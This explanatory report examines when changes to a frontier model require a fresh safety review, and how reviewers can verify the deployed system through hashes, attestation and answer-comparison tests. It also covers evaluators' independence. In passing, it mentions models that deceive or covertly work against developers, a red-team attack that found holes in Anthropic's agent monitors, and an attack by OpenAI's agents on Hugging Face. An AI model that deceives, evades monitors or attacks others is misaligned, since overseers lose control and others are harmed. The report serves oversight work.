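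The Code's ordinary rule already resembles a compensatory review. A developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further post-training, additional tools, more computation when the model runs, and serious incidents or near misses. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and report before putting the changed version on the market, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

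The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold, and an update is due if one of them occurs. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes with reasons, which would give a reviewer a good starting point.

A developer can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison applies to one type of risk at a time, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. To serve as a safe reference model, a model must meet three conditions:

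- It was on the market before the publication of the safety chapter in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

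- After identifying the possible risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause this type of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant state-of-the-art lightweight benchmark. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

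The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it had been allowed to skip for the new model.

A qualifying model is exempt from independent external evaluation for that type of risk. The developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators the free post-release access that the Code otherwise requires. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, it is also exempt from the six-monthly update.

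These provisions suit a smaller or weaker model much better than a retrained one. Benchmark scores mostly measure capability, so the comparison could miss a model that is no more capable but more likely to deceive. The last condition covers such differences only if the developer knows of them or has reason to suspect them, and lightweight tests may not reveal them. Models released before July 2025 can also serve as reference models without a full assessment under the Code, so the baseline for comparison may be weak.

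### Safety margins and alert thresholds

A safety margin is the gap between what a developer has measured and the level it considers dangerous. Under the rules drafted by Samwald and colleagues, the margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people might get around or switch off. The developer uses the margin to set an alert threshold, and starts a new review when a result crosses it, while the model is still below the dangerous level.

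METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has a risk level that could illustrate this. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, cyberattack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose the length of challenge that models can solve doubles every d months, and the developer needs r months to notice a rise and respond. The alert threshold should then be no higher than:

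alert threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(r/d)

If the length doubles every four months (d = 4), and the developer tests monthly and needs another month to respond (r = 2), the threshold is 8 ÷ 2^0.5, or about 5.7 hours. A developer that waited for a result of seven hours would probably finish its review after the model had passed eight hours.

The formula assumes steady growth, but a late change can produce a jump. A new tool might take Larch from three hours to nine overnight, with no test result in between. Any change that could plausibly cross the whole margin at once therefore needs its own test before release. Margins also work poorly for dispositions, which a short round of training can reverse without gradual warning signs.

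Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a fixed sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in October 2024 along with other specific testing methods. Anthropic explained in the change log of its current policy that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

### Fixed intervals in Anthropic's policy

Another option is to review everything at set intervals and require extra analysis only for unusual models. Under its current policy, Anthropic must supplement its regular risk reports, due every three to six months, with a separate analysis of a model in two situations:

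- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model for which it has publicly analysed the risks of chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research.
- It determines that a model used internally could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of every model for which it has publicly analysed such risks. It then has 30 days to publish.

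The policy doesn't define "significantly", and Anthropic makes both judgments itself. The rule for public models concerns capability, so a new model with the same capabilities and a worse disposition might not need a separate analysis until the next risk report.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a more measurable rule, which required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in efficiency) or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training. The word "accumulated" was useful because it made many small improvements count together. The earlier limit was three months, but Anthropic found that this made teams test more often at the expense of testing more thoroughly.

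The fictional changes to Larch show how differently these rules work.

| Change | Section 7 of the Opus 4.6 report | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another week of reinforcement learning | At least a partial new audit, unless the training counts as a patch | New assessment before release, if abilities or tendencies change materially | Separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
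| Looser misuse filter | Outside the report, which does not cover deliberate misuse by people | New assessment before release, if the change materially undermines the safety argument | Report the change if noteworthy, generally in the next risk report |
| Code tool | Not among the examples | New assessment before release, if the change is material; extra tools are a listed example | Separate analysis if Anthropic considers the result a significantly more capable model |
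| Edited system prompt | Not among the examples | New assessment before release, if tendencies change materially | No specific rule |

The Code covers the most kinds of change and is the only one of the three that generally requires the work before release. But much depends on what counts as "material", and the developer is the first to decide that. A safety case should turn such words into limits that someone can check. For Larch, it could name the approved tools and the number of flagged conversations that staff can read.

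### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed connecting such limits to live data. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, where engineers use safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold on the road. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold. When a measurement crosses its threshold, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to revise the argument, change the system or stop using it.

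This approach suits Larch's monitoring claim. The indicator would be the number of conversations flagged per day, and the threshold would be 500, the most that staff can read. If the developer released the looser filter anyway, the software would mark the claim on the first day the monitor flagged 640 conversations, even if nobody remembered that the filter affected the staff's workload.

Cârlan and colleagues tested their system only on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, which does not show how well the system would work for a model in public use. Later documents contain parts of the idea without the automation. Samwald and colleagues require developers to monitor models after release, partly to decide whether their reports need updating. Section 7 of the Opus 4.6 report includes numbers that could serve as indicators, such as the 60% score on SHADE-Arena.

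A dynamic safety case works best for frequent events that are easy to count. It is much less useful for rare disasters, because an indicator that counts them would give no warning until one had happened. Developers would need earlier signs, such as the number of new jailbreaks or attempts to get round a monitor. It also keeps any mistake in the original argument.

Indicators also depend on data. Tests can provide some before release, but the developer has no record yet of how the new combination behaves among real users. Dynamic safety cases are therefore better suited to deciding when to reopen a conclusion after release than to replacing compensatory review before it.

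### When to review the whole case again

A partial review is enough when the reviewer can name the claims that the changes leave unaffected and give a good reason for each. The reason can come from how the system is built, as with a separate filter on finished answers, or from a new test. A change's small size is not enough by itself.

The reviewer should look at the whole case again if any of the following happens:

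- The kind of argument changes, for example from one based on inability to one based on safeguards.
- A change opens a route to harm that the original analysis did not consider.
- A new test contradicts something the reviewer relied on when leaving other claims closed.
- The developer cannot produce a complete list of changes, or the reviewer finds an important one that was missing.
- The time or number of updates since the last full review reaches a limit set in advance.

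If the developer had insisted on keeping Larch's code tool, the case would have met the first two conditions. With the tool, Larch could solve some of the hard cyberattack tasks, so the developer would have needed to argue that safeguards could contain this ability. There had also been no reason for the original analysis to cover how Larch might damage other companies' computers. Without the tool, the four claims and the reasons for choosing them still made sense, so new evidence was enough.

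Further training is the hardest change to deal with because it is so common. It can undermine the evidence for every claim about the model's behaviour while leaving the safety case's reasoning intact. It makes sense to repeat the behavioural tests broadly but keep the parts of the review that cover the system's uses, the possible routes to harm and the logic of the argument, which could save a lot of work. For example, if only the weights changed, the team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming case could reuse much of its system model and list of hazards.

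Six months is a reasonable maximum between full reviews, given the intervals in the Code and in Anthropic's policy. The Code's exemption for similarly safe models is a mistake in this respect, because small changes are most likely to accumulate over a series of models that each differ slightly from the last. A reviewer can accept such a model on a partial review and still set a date for the next full one.

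If a change calls for a full review and there is no time for one before release, the reviewer should state that the earlier conclusion does not cover the new version. The developer can still release the reference version if it has kept a copy, or release the new version with the affected functions switched off if someone has tested it in that form.

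## Checking that the released system is the one reviewed

A reviewer's signature protects the public only if the developer releases the version the reviewer signed for. After Larch's reviewer signed off, an engineer could still put the looser filter back by mistake. Customers wouldn't know, because they can't see the developer's servers. A reviewer can look for such a change by checking the system's files, the hardware that runs it, or its answers.

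### Hashes and signed lists

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the tested weights and the released weights have the same hash, the files are identical. The reviewer can keep the hash without holding the weights, so the developer doesn't have to share them.

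The reviewer has to know where both hashes came from. Someone who tested a model through an API (a connection that lets software send it requests) and received a hash by email has only the developer's word that the hash belongs to that model. It is better to watch staff compute the hash on the machine that ran the tests, and again on the machines that serve the public. A different hash doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory changes the hash even if users would never notice a difference.

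A matching hash doesn't show that the filter or the system prompt is unchanged, because neither is in the weights file. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the Grok model with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Checking the hash of Grok's weights would not have revealed any of them.

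To cover these items, the developer can list every part of the configuration, with a hash or exact value for each, and sign the list with a private digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed this exact list and that nobody has altered it since. If an engineer put Larch's looser filter back, the comparison would look like this:

| Item | Signed entry | Found on the server | Match |
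|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of checkpoint 15 | Same hash | Yes |
| Misuse filter | Hash of version 7 | Hash of the looser filter | **No** |
| System prompt | Hash of version 4 | Same hash | Yes |
| Tools | No code tool | No code tool | Yes |

The signature shows who vouches for the list, not that the list is complete or that the servers follow it. If the developer forgot to include a rule that sends some requests to an older model, the signature would still be valid.

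If a filter's threshold is one of the 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00, anyone who sees its hash can find it by hashing each one and comparing. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random string to the value before hashing it, and show that string only to the reviewer.

### Tang's comparison with software builds

In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, argues that outsiders currently cannot confirm that an inspector tested the system the public uses, or that the published transcript is complete, even if the inspector used open-source tools. The "Model 4.5" that people use today and the one they use tomorrow might be different models.

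Tang contrasts this with operating systems. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Each component has a hash, and together the hashes form a "software bill of materials". Tang calls this the norm even for proprietary systems, though it is easier with open-source software because outsiders have the code to rebuild. The list of identified components carries over to AI, but independent rebuilding does not, because nobody outside a frontier developer could repeat a training run to check whether it gives the same weights.

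She proposes three steps:

1. The developer publishes an identity hash for each deployed snapshot as part of the model's name, and makes it possible to replay the model's answers exactly.
2. It runs the tests reported in the system card inside protected hardware, which makes a permanent record of the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs.
3. It places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a date or condition for revealing it, such as when public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk. People can then check the old hash and transcripts.

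The first step gives people a precise name for the system they are using, but until someone can inspect that system, they have to trust the developer to apply the name correctly. The third step lets someone check, possibly years after the decision to release. It would deter a developer from lying about the hash, but it couldn't help a reviewer who has to decide before the release.

Tang suggests filling the gap with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular hidden model produced a particular answer, but these have been far too slow. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a model with 68 million parameters. The model in Buhl and colleagues' example safety case has about 15,000 times as many parameters.

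### Hardware attestation

Attestation replaces the developer's statement about a server with one from the server's own chips. It usually works as follows:

1. The processor runs the software in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter.
2. As the software loads, the hardware computes its hash.
3. The chip signs the hash with a key linked to its manufacturer.
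4. A reviewer elsewhere confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

If the approved software also loads only weights, prompts and filters that match the signed list, this check covers the whole reference version, but only on the machine that supplied the attestation. A developer could run one attested server for reviewers and unattested servers for everyone else, so each user's software would need to require an attestation when it connects. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype meant to let users verify that they are interacting with a model that passed an audit.

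In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test questions, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. A less realistic trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, had used only the old GPT-2 model and public data, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software for both trials.

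MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the trial's limits, drawing on the technical report. Some of Google's code could not be inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Someone who suspected Google of substituting a model would still have had to trust Google. The trial also used a model that fitted on a single graphics processor, whereas larger models need clusters.

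Most of the trial's expense came from legal agreements and code review. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost, by the chip maker's measurements. But the trial was designed to protect each side's secrets during a test, so an attestation from its enclave is not evidence about the servers that answer the public's requests to Gemini.

### Comparing the system's answers

A reviewer without access to the servers can compare answers from the released system with answers from the reference version. Gao and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. In their main experiments, they gave each system the same 25 prompts, each asking it to continue a Wikipedia passage. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long.

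The test scores two answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they have the same token. It then combines the average scores:

difference = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same system, the three averages should be about equal and the difference close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two API answers at 22, and one of each at 18. The difference is 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random sets and count how often the difference is at least 6.

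Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed or watermarked. Its median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision. The test nearly always told unrelated models apart, but distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, only 76% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, the team then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. It flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company may have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

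These results describe services from two years ago. Anyone could generate reference answers from Llama because Meta publishes its weights. For a closed model, however, the reviewer has to collect the answers while they have access to the reference version, or they will have nothing to compare with later.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of a match. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that passing does not certify that a reseller is serving the model faithfully. The result also depends on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions. No number of Wikipedia passages would reveal Larch's looser filter, because neither filter would block them, so the reviewer needs borderline requests about chemicals.

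### Sampling, numerical differences and routing

Two sets of answers can differ even when the developer has changed nothing. A model normally picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so it rarely gives the same long answer twice. Setting it to always pick the most likely token removes this randomness but not all the variation. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the probabilities vary slightly with the chips the server uses and the other requests it is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. The developer would have to control all these sources of variation to produce the exact replays that Tang wants.

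Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", request one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They could detect a single step of fine-tuning in small open models by averaging ten measurements. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

They watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes, including nine among the 14 endpoints that Fireworks ran. However, the method needs probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, provided them. The method also can't distinguish a new system prompt from new chips. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for probabilities by looking for prompts on which a small change to the model visibly alters the answer.

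Frequent checks also cause false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a system that never changed. Keeping the number below one a year requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per test.

Routing causes a different problem because one name can cover several models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider may send requests to another variant when the advertised one is busy. A dishonest provider could also mix answers from two models. If 1% of requests go to another model, a reviewer who collects 250 answers has a 92% chance of receiving at least one from it (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92), but one or two unusual answers barely affect an average. A dishonest provider could also recognize test questions and treat them differently, so reviewers should send ordinary-looking requests from ordinary accounts as well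 as from the account the developer gave them.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for the unusual answers individually. They calculate how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjust for the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch, and count the answers that remain very surprising. When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, they detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. On 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

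They also adapted Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each answer among others the auditor has generated. When the thresholds allowed for the different settings honest companies use, neither test ever detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

Such tests can miss changes that matter to a safety reviewer. When the substitute was the advertised model's previous release, running on the developer's own platform, Mei and colleagues detected it at most 7% of the time in long answers, even when it handled a quarter of the requests. Two checkpoints from the final weeks before a release may be at least as similar. Mei and colleagues also designed their test to catch companies that sell a cheaper model under a false name, so it tolerates differences in settings, including a default system prompt. A safety reviewer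 may need to detect a changed system prompt.

### AI Assurance Levels and findings that lapse

How much of this a reviewer can check depends on what the developer allows. Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Reliance on the company's word | Check on what the company is running | When feasible |
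|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Heavy; auditors accept most formal statements | Not among the usual methods | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them | Statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Little; auditors can examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
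| AAL-4, very high | Almost none; the audit should withstand deliberate deception | Hardware attestation and tamper-evident records | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit can therefore be expensive and still rely on the company's word that the released system is the one tested.

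AVERI's trial used attestation, a method from AAL-4, but that does not make the trial an AAL-4 audit, because the level depends on everything the auditors can see, including the company's other systems, its computing hardware and its staff. At AAL-2, the check is only as reliable as the signature. Given how poorly *API-TAIL* detected a previous release, auditors should ask for token probabilities as well as answers, and for hashes taken from the live servers.

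A check can confirm a match only for the day it is done. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification include validity conditions, which would specify the model version, safety configuration and route to users, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded automatically until auditors had reviewed the change. Certifications could also have an expiry date, and companies would be expected to announce changes in advance.

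Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change to an AI system. If every new hash cancelled a certification, even a harmless change in how the developer stores the weights would cancel it, and people would soon ignore the warnings. If only a measured change in behaviour counted, a new filter could go unnoticed until someone sent a request that triggered it.

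A workable rule for Larch would be to suspend the reviewer's conclusion whenever the weights, filter, prompt or tools differ from the signed list. If the developer only moves the same files to different chips, the rule would require only a new comparison of answers.

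## Who sets the review's timetable and who can delay release

Suspending a reviewer's conclusion does not take a product off the market. If Larch's reviewer found the looser filter back on the live servers, the developer could admit the mismatch and keep Larch running. What happens next depends on which of four powers the reviewer has:

- seeing the system, the records of its development and the people who built it;
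- publishing findings without the developer's approval;
- requiring an answer, so that the developer must repair a fault, rebut the finding or state openly that it accepts the risk;
- delaying the release until the developer has met some condition.

A reviewer who cannot delay a release must persuade someone who can while there is still time to act. Suppose a review takes 20 business days, the developer needs 10 to fix the problems it finds, and a compensatory review of the fixes takes 5. The review must then start 35 business days (seven weeks) before the planned release. In the illustrative eight-week timeline from first checkpoint to release, that is one week after the first checkpoint.

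### Who can stop a release

The largest developers mainly give the power to hold back a model to internal bodies. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept a safety case before an external release. The six outsiders who reviewed the scheming case had no part in that body's decisions.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request external reviews, approve the company's choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings. The trust can therefore reject a reviewer it considers too friendly to the company, although the company still proposes the names. None of these rights lets the trust or the reviewer postpone a release.

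The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in commitments it made to Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The committee's members sit on the nonprofit's board, so it is not an independent reviewer in the sense used here, but an independent reviewer would want to be able to reach it.

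Reviewers' terms of access determine whether they can reach a body with the authority to delay release. Britain's nuclear regulator expects those who provide independent challenge to have this kind of access. If an AI system's reviewers have contact only with the team that wrote the safety case, they may never speak to anyone with that authority.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Developers generally choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

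Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could still meet Anthropic's condition, because a firm of its size hardly depends on one customer. It would fail the stricter condition in an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

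METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still needs developers' cooperation. In its study of AI agents at four companies, METR tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. According to a reader's comment on the study, METR acknowledged in a footnote that any company could have left the process silently.

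### What happened to the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

Until then, reviewers' access to models had grown faster than their freedom to publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, as saying that it could not reliably judge the launched version of GPT-4 without experiments on the final model. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's unedited reasoning before release. However, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its summary (METR, 2026).

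As late as 5 October, despite the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

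#### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. However, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the risk assessment needs them. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

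Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. This is a clear improvement on METR's reviews from earlier in the year, when Anthropic could have blocked publication.

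Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, but Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

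Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR's team works for a nonprofit that is there at Anthropic's invitation.

#### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

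| Assessor | What it examines | Terms that limit the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
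| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo may publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI's staff only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

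These terms give the assessors less access than an employee has. Thezvi notes that they cannot use OpenAI's Slack, where employees presumably hold much of their everyday discussion, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the research teams' members. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

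In OpenAI's favour, the assessors receive material that testers of a finished model rarely see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI calls this a first phase, which it and Transluce intend to follow in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That information could be the most useful part of the programme for a reviewer of safety cases.

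Limited time on site can make a review less reliable. In an earlier inquiry, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. They initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

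Reviewers' access also depends on whether employees feel free to tell them about problems they wouldn't otherwise know to ask about. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the three reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

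### What laws and agreements require

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside review before release. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test each new model unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They are also exempt if they searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, they must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

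The developer must give its report on the model to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. Officials may therefore not see the full argument until three weeks after the public starts using the model. The developer must send later updates within five business days of confirming them, and first reports of serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

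Neither the evaluators nor the AI Office approves a model before release. But under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it if it refuses. The Commission is more likely to use these powers after a release than before one.

American rules depend more on disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new model. The report must include the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were.

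Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models. A developer could use the certificate as a defence if sued over injury or property damage. Certification would be voluntary, so a reviewer's influence would come from the legal protection that developers stood to lose.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI cites its four November pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, but none of them is a review of a particular release.

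| Arrangement | Timing | See | Publish | Require an answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Before release | Final checkpoint and unedited reasoning | Only with OpenAI's approval | No | No |
| External review under Anthropic's policy | Periodic | Nearly all of the risk report | Yes, except confidential information | Anthropic expects to spend some time on questions | No |
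| METR's team inside Anthropic | Ongoing | Much as an employee would | Yes, with narrow redactions | Staff may share information as with a colleague | No |
| OpenAI's pilots | Fixed periods, not tied to a release | Agreed material and staff | Yes, with redactions and other limits | Agreed process for disputes | No |
| EU Code and AI Act | Before release, then after changes and incidents | Evaluators test the model; the AI Office gets the full report | Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office | The Commission can demand information | The Commission can seek restriction or withdrawal |
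| White House accord | No set time | Left to each company | Left to each company | No | No |

### Whether outside findings change decisions

The broadest evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues (November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

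Of these findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

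The study counts a developer as not having responded if it repaired a fault without announcing it, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of serious findings. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, the true response rate would be 57% rather than 14%. The researchers also judged which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and other people might judge these differently.

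The study could make companies look more responsive than they are. A developer that can block publication may keep the findings it least likes out of the sample, and a company can credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. The study is therefore strongest as evidence about accountability. In most cases, outsiders cannot confirm that anyone acted on a serious warning.

Individual cases show that outside testing can lead to changes. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and METR (2026) reported that some had since been patched. Anthropic also retrained Claude Opus 4 after Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot, but it is unclear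 whether Apollo's advice led to the retraining, because Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour.

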